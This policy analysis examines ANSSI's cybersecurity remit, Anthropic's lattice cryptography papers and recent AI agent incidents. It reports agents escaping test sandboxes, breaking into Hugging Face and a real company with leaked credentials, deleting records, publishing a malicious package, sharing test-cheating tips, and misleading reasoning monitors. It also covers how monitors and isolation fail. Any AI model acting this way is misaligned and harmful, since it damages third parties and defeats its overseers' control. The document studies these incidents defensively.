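ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, obtained access to Mythos 5 in September after months of negotiation. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a European Commission spokesman confirming this. But Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which is better at cybersecurity, on 1 September, and ENISA did not have access to it. An evaluation by ENISA could therefore be out of date before it was finished.

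Nothing public indicates that ANSSI or INESIA obtained their own access to Mythos later in 2026. ENISA could share its findings with them, and ANSSI can test models on general sale, including Fable. Neither fully replaces testing the strongest model directly, because ENISA may not ask the questions that matter most to France, and a public version's safeguards can hide the model's capabilities. CIANum wants Europe to build its evaluation capacity around INESIA and leading AI laboratories. Campus Cyber proposes an independent European test site that could involve ANSSI and ENISA. Either would need secure premises as well as access to the models. When ENISA received Mythos 5, Anthropic had just disclosed that a misconfigured test had let the model reach the open internet, where it tried to place a malicious package in a public software repository.

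### Anthropic's attack on lattices

Replacing cryptography takes organisations years, whereas they can patch ordinary flaws in days. In its opinion of 4 December 2026, ANSSI responded to several new publications on the mathematics behind cryptography and analysed in detail the four papers Anthropic had published on 1 December. Otto (2026) writes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic produced the results with unreleased Claude models.

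The papers concern *post-quantum cryptography*, which organisations are adopting because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the public-key methods that now protect most internet traffic. Much of it uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The security of these lattice methods depends on problems such as finding the grid point closest to a given position, which is easy in two dimensions but extremely hard in several hundred.

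One version of the problem hides a secret in equations that are slightly wrong. If the secret numbers are *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, and arithmetic works as on a 17-hour clock, where 18 becomes 1, then two correct equations are 2*a* + 7*b* = 7 and 6*a* + *b* = 6. The owner of the secret publishes them with small errors, changing the results to 8 and 5. Someone who solves the published equations in the usual way gets *a* = 13 and *b* = 12 instead of 3 and 5. An attacker could try every possibility with two unknowns, but real systems have hundreds.

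In an *unstructured* lattice, the multipliers in these equations (2, 7, 6 and 1 in the example) are all random. In a *structured* lattice, they follow a pattern, so a short list of numbers determines a large block of equations. This makes the cryptography faster and the keys smaller, but the pattern may help an attacker. ML-KEM, the American standard for agreeing on a secret key, uses structured lattices, as do the signature standards ML-DSA and FN-DSA. FrodoKEM, an ISO standard, uses unstructured ones. A FrodoKEM public key is about 13 times as large as an ML-KEM key of similar strength (15,632 bytes against 1,184).

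Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern. Using it against the current standards would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a figure Le Monde Informatique's *IA et cryptographie* (2026) also gives. For comparison, ANSSI puts the number of electrons in the universe at 2²⁵⁶. If every electron had performed a billion billion operations a second since the Big Bang, the total would be only about 2³⁷⁴. ANSSI calls the attack "galactic", and it requires far more computation than the best attacks already known, which are themselves infeasible.

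Cryptographers still take the result seriously because of how its cost grows. For earlier attacks, the cost rises exponentially with the size of the lattice problem. The cost of the new one rises much more slowly, so it eventually becomes the cheaper of the two. The following figures come from two invented formulas, 2 to the power 0.3*n* for an old attack and 2 to the power (log₂ *n*)³ for a new one, where *n* is the size of the problem:

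| Size *n* | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2¹⁵⁴ | 2⁷²⁹ |
| 4,096 | 2¹²²⁹ | 2¹⁷²⁸ |
| 16,384 | 2⁴⁹¹⁵ | 2²⁷⁴⁴ |

The new attack wins only in the last row, at a size nobody uses and a cost nobody could pay.

### What it means for ML-KEM and FrodoKEM

Based on current knowledge, ML-KEM remains safe to use. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. Anthropic also reported no improvement in ordinary-computer attacks on any mainstream lattice system.

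The longer-term security of ML-KEM is less certain. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose cryptographers saw the papers two weeks before publication, expects other researchers to improve the attack soon. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), CIRG says it does not know whether the improvements will ever threaten the real standards. If they do, larger keys may help less than cryptographers used to think, because security against this type of attack grows slowly with key size.

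The papers strengthen the case for FrodoKEM. The new attack doesn't apply to the unstructured lattices it uses, and Anthropic's other results support the view that the problems behind it are hard. ANSSI and CIRG both count this in its favour. A bank that protects a few very sensitive connections could reasonably accept FrodoKEM's larger keys, but they may be too great a burden for a busy website or a small device.

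ANSSI recommends *hybrid* schemes, which combine an established method with a post-quantum one. Two computers use each method to agree on a secret, then mix both secrets into the final key, so an attacker has to break both methods. If someone finds a way to break ML-KEM, a post-quantum method, with an ordinary computer, the older method will still protect the connection.

This hybrid would not help much against an improved version of Anthropic's attack. The attack needs a large quantum computer, which could presumably break the older method too. Protecting against it requires combining two post-quantum methods based on different mathematics, such as ML-KEM and a method that uses error-correcting codes. ANSSI's call for standards based on varied problems is consistent with this approach, and CIRG explicitly encourages hybrids with different mathematical foundations. For most organisations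 today, the ordinary hybrid is still a sensible choice because it is available now and guards against mistakes in both new software and new mathematics.

ANSSI also advises choosing the highest security level possible and building in *crypto-agility*, the ability to change algorithms during a product's life. Suppose the hospital buys a scanner to use for fifteen years. If the manufacturer can change the encryption algorithm through a software update, a technician can fix a weakness discovered in 2032 during a maintenance visit. If the algorithm is built into a chip, the hospital may have to disconnect the scanner or buy another. The hospital should ask the manufacturer to demonstrate a change of algorithm before signing the contract.

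### Old advice with a new reason

Most of this advice is older than Anthropic's papers. ANSSI presents the recommendations as a reminder and says it has given the same ones for many years. ASDNews (2025) reported ANSSI's deadlines of 2027 and 2030 a year earlier, and the September call to action by ANSSI and its G7 partners also came before the papers. Le Monde Informatique reports that ANSSI is keeping its target of moving sensitive systems by the end of 2030, which is a more accurate description than the article's headline that ANSSI is calling for organisations to "accelerate".

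The opinion does change the emphasis by counting AI among the threats to cryptography and treating crypto-agility as more important than ever. This is a sound response to a result that nobody can yet use. It would have made little sense to bring the deadline forward because of an attack that needs more computing resources than existing ones, or to delay the move to new standards because one of them might have a weakness. CIRG points out that the older methods are much easier for a quantum computer to break. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and other companies joined the American NSA in urging a fast transition.

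The hospital has reason to start now regardless of AI, because an attacker can copy encrypted data today and keep it until a quantum computer can decrypt it. If the hospital finishes its migration at the end of 2030 and its patients' letters must stay secret for 20 years, the last letters it sends with the old encryption need to withstand attack until 2050. Changing the algorithms won't protect letters that someone has already copied, so the hospital should begin with the connections that carry patients' letters.

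## Judging how far security measures cover safety and alignment

Nearly all of ANSSI's advice on AI assumes that a person or group is trying to misuse the system. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems without anyone asking them to. Such cases are hard to fit into ANSSI's definition of AI cybersecurity, which requires an attacker.

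### The definition and its three borderline examples

ANSSI defines the cybersecurity of an AI system as the study of its vulnerabilities and the measures that remedy them, to guarantee confidentiality, integrity and availability against an attacker. The vulnerabilities can be in a single component, in how the components fit together, or in the links with the organisation's other systems. The analysis also covers the model's training.

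ANSSI considers attackers who can only send queries and attackers who control the whole machine. It also considers those who know the model's architecture, see its intermediate calculations, or can read or change part of the training data. In all these cases the AI system is the target, and the definition doesn't cover an AI system that attacks.

ANSSI also classes wrong answers, hallucinations and poor performance as matters of *sûreté de fonctionnement*, or safety, rather than cybersecurity. It distinguishes the two fields by the presence of an attacker and malicious intent, both of which are absent in safety.

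ANSSI still deals with a safety failure if it could indirectly weaken cybersecurity. It gives three examples:

- *Document classification.* An AI system labels an organisation's documents by sensitivity. If a label is wrong, the document may get too little protection.
- *Code generation.* A coding assistant produces vulnerable code, which developers build into an application. An attacker could later exploit the flaw.
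- *Firewall rules.* An AI system turns requests in plain language into firewall rules. If a rule is too permissive, an attacker could use it to enter the network.

The document example covers more than the other two because it doesn't need an attacker. A receptionist who opens a mislabelled salary list out of curiosity has breached its confidentiality. In this case at least, ANSSI considers the harm regardless of who intended it.

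The worst event in the hypothetical hospital's risk analysis is outside ANSSI's field if the assistant causes it by mistake. A patient may die because the assistant made up a dose, but no computer system has become less secure. ANSSI makes another exception for security products, since an intrusion detector that misses attacks is a security problem. It handles these products under "cybersecurity through AI".

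### An injected instruction and an invented package

The criminal's email to the cardiology office, with its hidden instructions to send out patients' letters, is clearly a cybersecurity case because someone intends harm and the target is confidential data. The model's difficulty separating instructions from other text is also a reliability problem, which its developer might reduce through better training. The incident still belongs to cybersecurity because ANSSI's criteria concern what caused it, not how it might be remedied.

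A package name invented by a model can start as a safety failure and later become part of an attack, without any change in the model. Suppose the hospital's coding assistant recommends a package that doesn't exist. In March, a programmer tries to install it, gets an error message and loses five minutes. In April, an attacker registers the name and publishes malware under it, and the next programmer to follow the recommendation installs the malware.

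In ANSSI's code example, an AI model suggests a library that does not exist, and an attacker later registers its name. Nobody will warn developers when that happens, so they have to start the library checks in R30 beforehand. An organisation should therefore treat any error that an attacker could exploit as a security problem from the start.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit software flaws. One was an internal prototype that it did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to reveal the models' full ability, and ran the tests in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI, agents running on the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied them with software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions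 to the test, found login details that its users had left exposed online, and broke into parts of its production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI says these actions were unintended and resulted from the models' attempts to solve the test.

Hugging Face dealt with the break-in before it knew the source. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how detection tools based on language models flagged the compromise, and how the company used more AI to reconstruct an attack with over 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face disclosed the incident publicly on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day.

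Anthropic reported four incidents, all during tests built by the same outside partner. Each model was given a fictional target to break into and told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its target, recognised that it was real and attacked it anyway, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

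Better instructions would probably have helped with Opus 4.7 in these incidents, but they look like a poor defence against Mythos 5. One could blame the people who set up the tests, because they told the models to attack something and none of the instructions specified which systems were off limits. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but changed its mind after restarting the models from points in the original runs with altered evidence. Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

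Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment: "biased reasoning", where a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and "recklessness", where it keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task. Misalignment here means only that a model pursued its assigned task by means its developers did not want.

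### How the victim's agency should class them

The intrusions by OpenAI's agents fit only part of ANSSI's description of cybersecurity, because the agents attacked Hugging Face but no person meant to harm it. The intrusions don't fit the exception for safety failures well either. In ANSSI's examples, an AI system's mistake weakens its own organisation's security, whereas these agents broke into another company.

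The question is easier to answer from the victim's side. Suppose a developer's agent uses a leaked password to copy 3,000 patients' letters from the hospital. The hospital has to block the access, change the password, find out what the agent took and inform the authorities. Under the EU's data protection law, it would normally have 72 hours to notify CNIL, whether the breach was accidental or deliberate. It couldn't wait to find out the intruder's motives. Hugging Face, for example, learned who was behind its intrusion a week after the intrusion had ended.

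ANSSI should class a break-in by an AI agent as a computer intrusion, based on what happened to the victim, and record its origin separately. If the classification depended on intent, a criminal or a foreign state could claim that its agent had acted alone. The origin still matters for the response, because police can pursue a criminal, but only the developer can change how it trains and contains its agents. A government that mistook an escaped agent for a foreign intelligence service might also retaliate against a country that had no part in the intrusion.

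ANSSI still groups the sources of threats into states, criminals and activists, with no category for AI agents that act outside their instructions. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées* (2026), Strubel told deputies that espionage and sabotage differ in intention, not technique, so anyone able to infiltrate a system could in theory disrupt it. The same reasoning supports preparing for AI agents according to what they can do. Adding a fourth category for them would be a small change.

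How a developer classifies an incident also affects the victim. In another 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents took over a wiki site and used it as a message board to share tips on cheating in tests. OpenAI considered this misalignment, according to Fortune (2026). SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI filed the episode under research, which it has usually communicated in publications such as system cards (documents describing a model's behaviour). By contrast, it handled the Hugging Face breach through its ordinary incident response and disclosed it the day after confirming the link. Yet the wiki had also suffered a loss of integrity, in ANSSI's terms, because outsiders had changed its content without permission.

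OpenAI argued that the AI industry has no standard for disclosing incidents of unintended model behaviour. A reasonable rule would be to tell the affected organisation as soon as an agent has acted on its systems without permission, and to decide how to classify the incident afterwards.

### Alignment and loss of control in ANSSI's documents

In the text of its 2024 guide, ANSSI uses the word "alignment" only for a stage of training. It notes that retraining often repeats only the fine-tuning or alignment stage, and warns that stored conversations may be used for alignment through human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers help to adjust it. ANSSI also suggests using the alignment stage to stop a coding model from producing deliberately malicious code. This suggestion is the closest the guide comes to shaping what a model tends to do, and its aim is to stop people from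 misusing the model.

ANSSI expects AI systems to misbehave even without an attacker. It presents the filters around a model as protection against malicious requests "or undesired behaviour by the AI system", and R9 and R15 also allow for hallucinations and inconsistent answers. But ANSSI treats these failures as errors, and none of its recommendations covers a system that looks for a way round a rule that blocks it.

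The joint risk analysis doesn't mention alignment in this sense either. The closest it comes to loss of control is a scenario in which people become too dependent on AI, which the Canadian summary restates as losing control of information systems. Neither version involves an agent that resists people.

The advice that ANSSI and its partners give on human approval also applies to misaligned agents, such as a model that pursues its task recklessly, because it works whatever the cause of a bad output.

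### Which measures work against a misaligned agent

*Isolation* (R12 and R28) is the most clearly useful measure, although ANSSI recommends it to stop attackers from moving between systems. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI's environment had network controls, but its agents needed software packages, so the company let them reach one internal service, which had a flaw. An organisation has to treat every permitted connection as a possible way out for an agent, just as it would for an intruder.

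*Least privilege* means giving each user or program only the access its task requires. OpenAI had given many agents the same login details for the package service, and it removed those details from new research work after discovering the problem. The victim has to apply least privilege too, because OpenAI could restrict its own accounts, but only Hugging Face could limit what an exposed Hugging Face login gave access to.

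*Human approval* (R9) works if ordinary software enforces it and the agent can't change that software. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents had gained administrator-level control of the package service, so an approval screen running there would have offered very little protection.

An agent's explanation can also mislead the person approving its action. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after it has acted, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the whole environment as a simulation. Its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. The risk of being misled is another reason for an approval screen to show the hospital's secretary the recipient and the attachments instead of the agent's explanation.

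*Logs* (R29) can show what an agent did as well as what an attacker did, but there may be too many for people to read. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of test runs and missed an incident. It then searched 481 million records, and an automatic scan passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. One person reading a record a minute for 1,600 hours a year would need about 96 years to read those 9.2 million. The organisation also has to keep its logs where the agent can't alter them.

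Even a good alert does little good if staff misjudge it. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. On-call staff correctly traced the scanning to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Finding an internal source may have reassured them, and ANSSI's distinction between attacks and malfunctions could lead to the same mistake elsewhere. Fortune (2026) describes real-time or near-real-time monitoring as critical to preventing another such breach.

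Other measures depend more on the system's cooperation. Tests before release (R23 and R24) are informative only if the system behaves the same way afterwards. Anthropic's own testing had not revealed misalignment this severe. When Anthropic later recreated the Mythos 5 scenario, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how often they would do it on the real internet. Even 30% is high, since if ten runs were independent, the chance of at least one harmful action would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

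The filters in R25 can also miss messages between agents. OpenAI's agents left notes for one another in the package service, and such notes need not contain anything a filter would recognise as malicious or sensitive. Written instructions are weaker still, since the risk here is a model that ignores its instructions.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now wants explicit limits in the instructions, checks that the environment is sealed, and monitoring that can intervene immediately. ANSSI has long recommended this approach, known as defence in depth. For each layer, an operator should ask whether it would still work if the AI system tried to get round it, since a sealed network would but a written instruction might not.

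### Whether ANSSI's remit should stay narrow

ANSSI has a good case for limiting its work to protection against attackers. It describes its legal mission as cybersecurity and cyberdefence. It can also test the properties it protects, such as whether a finance clerk can open a disciplinary file. No comparable test exists for whether a model will pursue its task responsibly, and Anthropic says that designing evaluations that reliably represent a model's behaviour in use is an open research problem. If ANSSI certified that a model was aligned, buyers might trust a certificate backed by little evidence.

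Another reason is that ethics, privacy and some other subjects are outside ANSSI's expertise, so its 2024 guide refers readers to ENISA, Germany's BSI, America's NIST and CNIL for these. The nineteen foreign partners in the joint risk analysis also want cybersecurity agencies and AI safety institutes to define their respective responsibilities.

ANSSI also gives priority to conventional attacks, which it considers the most credible. In ANSSI's statement after the Paris summit, Strubel wanted a discussion free of both "merchants of fear" and "merchants of dreams". ANSSI still finds industrial equipment with trivial passwords, so it has plenty to do without studying the alignment of language models.

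The case for a wider remit comes mainly from OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their own incidents, although neither company was writing about ANSSI. OpenAI drew lessons for both security and alignment from the same intrusion, and its plan to prevent another covers both. Anthropic had the full records and could rerun the models, but it still explained its incidents first as operational failures and later as misalignment. A national agency would have much less information in the first days of an incident, so it can't base its decision to get involved on which explanation is right.

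Capable agents also make the "no attacker" category more dangerous. A model's unprompted mistake was usually a bad answer when ANSSI published the 2024 guide, but by 2026 it could be a break-in at another company. In Boero's article, six French cybersecurity experts discuss whether an AI could hack an entire country, and the headline quotes the view that "technically, nothing prevents it". That is only a judgement about what is possible, but it suggests that specialists in ANSSI's field now see autonomous agents as part of their subject.

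The legal argument for a narrow remit is weak where an intrusion has a victim in France, because ANSSI is already responsible for defending that victim, whoever or whatever broke in, and needs no new law to do so. The argument from expertise is stronger, but it leaves a gap, because the only French body among the four the guide lists is CNIL, which deals with personal data. A new body may not fill the gap either. The chair of the May hearing in the Assemblée nationale said that the Prime Minister had announced a national authority for digital technology and AI, but that its task would be to impose security rules on ministries.

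The best argument for keeping ANSSI's remit narrow is that alignment is so hard to test, which is reason enough for ANSSI not to certify a model's intentions. But it can test whether an agent can get out of its environment, because that depends on networks and access rights. With very little work, it could also reword its recommendations on isolation and approval to cover an AI system that acts against its operator's wishes. It can add this advice to its guide to agents, where operators would naturally look for it.

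### The British institute and INESIA

The United Kingdom has given the study of misaligned models, which falls outside ANSSI's definition of cybersecurity, to a separate body. The AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the government department responsible for science and technology. Its remit includes the misuse of advanced models, for example in cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons. Although its name now refers only to security, its remit also includes the possibility that people could lose control of the models, and it funds research on alignment.

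ANSSI's closest British counterpart is the NCSC, which remains a cybersecurity agency. The British arrangement therefore supports ANSSI's view that one agency needn't do everything. What France needs to match is the institute that works alongside the agency:

| Body | Attacks by people | Errors without an attacker | Misaligned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANSSI | Its main task | Only if they weaken security | Outside its definition |
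| INESIA | Through its work on securing advanced models | Through its work on reliability and performance | Not named in its three missions |
| UK AI Security Institute | Studies the misuse of advanced models | Concentrates on serious risks | Studies loss of control and alignment |

The British institute is only a partial solution, because it isn't a regulator and its access to unreleased models depends on agreements with their developers. Testing dangerous models also creates risks. Anthropic mentions an incident that the institute reported during its tests of Mythos 5. Before doing the same work, a French team would need the isolation that ANSSI recommends.

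INESIA fills only part of the gap. Its mission to secure advanced models is broad enough to include alignment, but it has no staff of its own, no known access to a model like Mythos 5 and no known role in responding to incidents. If an escaped agent broke into the hospital, CERT-FR could help contain the intrusion, but somebody would still have to obtain the developer's records and work out why the agent did it.

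The AI Act requires providers of the largest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission. It is less clear how far this duty applies to a prototype that a company uses only internally, like the main model in the Hugging Face intrusion.

The SGDSN oversees ANSSI and helps to steer INESIA, so it is well placed to assign responsibilities in advance. It could decide that CERT-FR assists the victim, INESIA's members examine the agent's behaviour, and a named official asks the developer for its records the same day.
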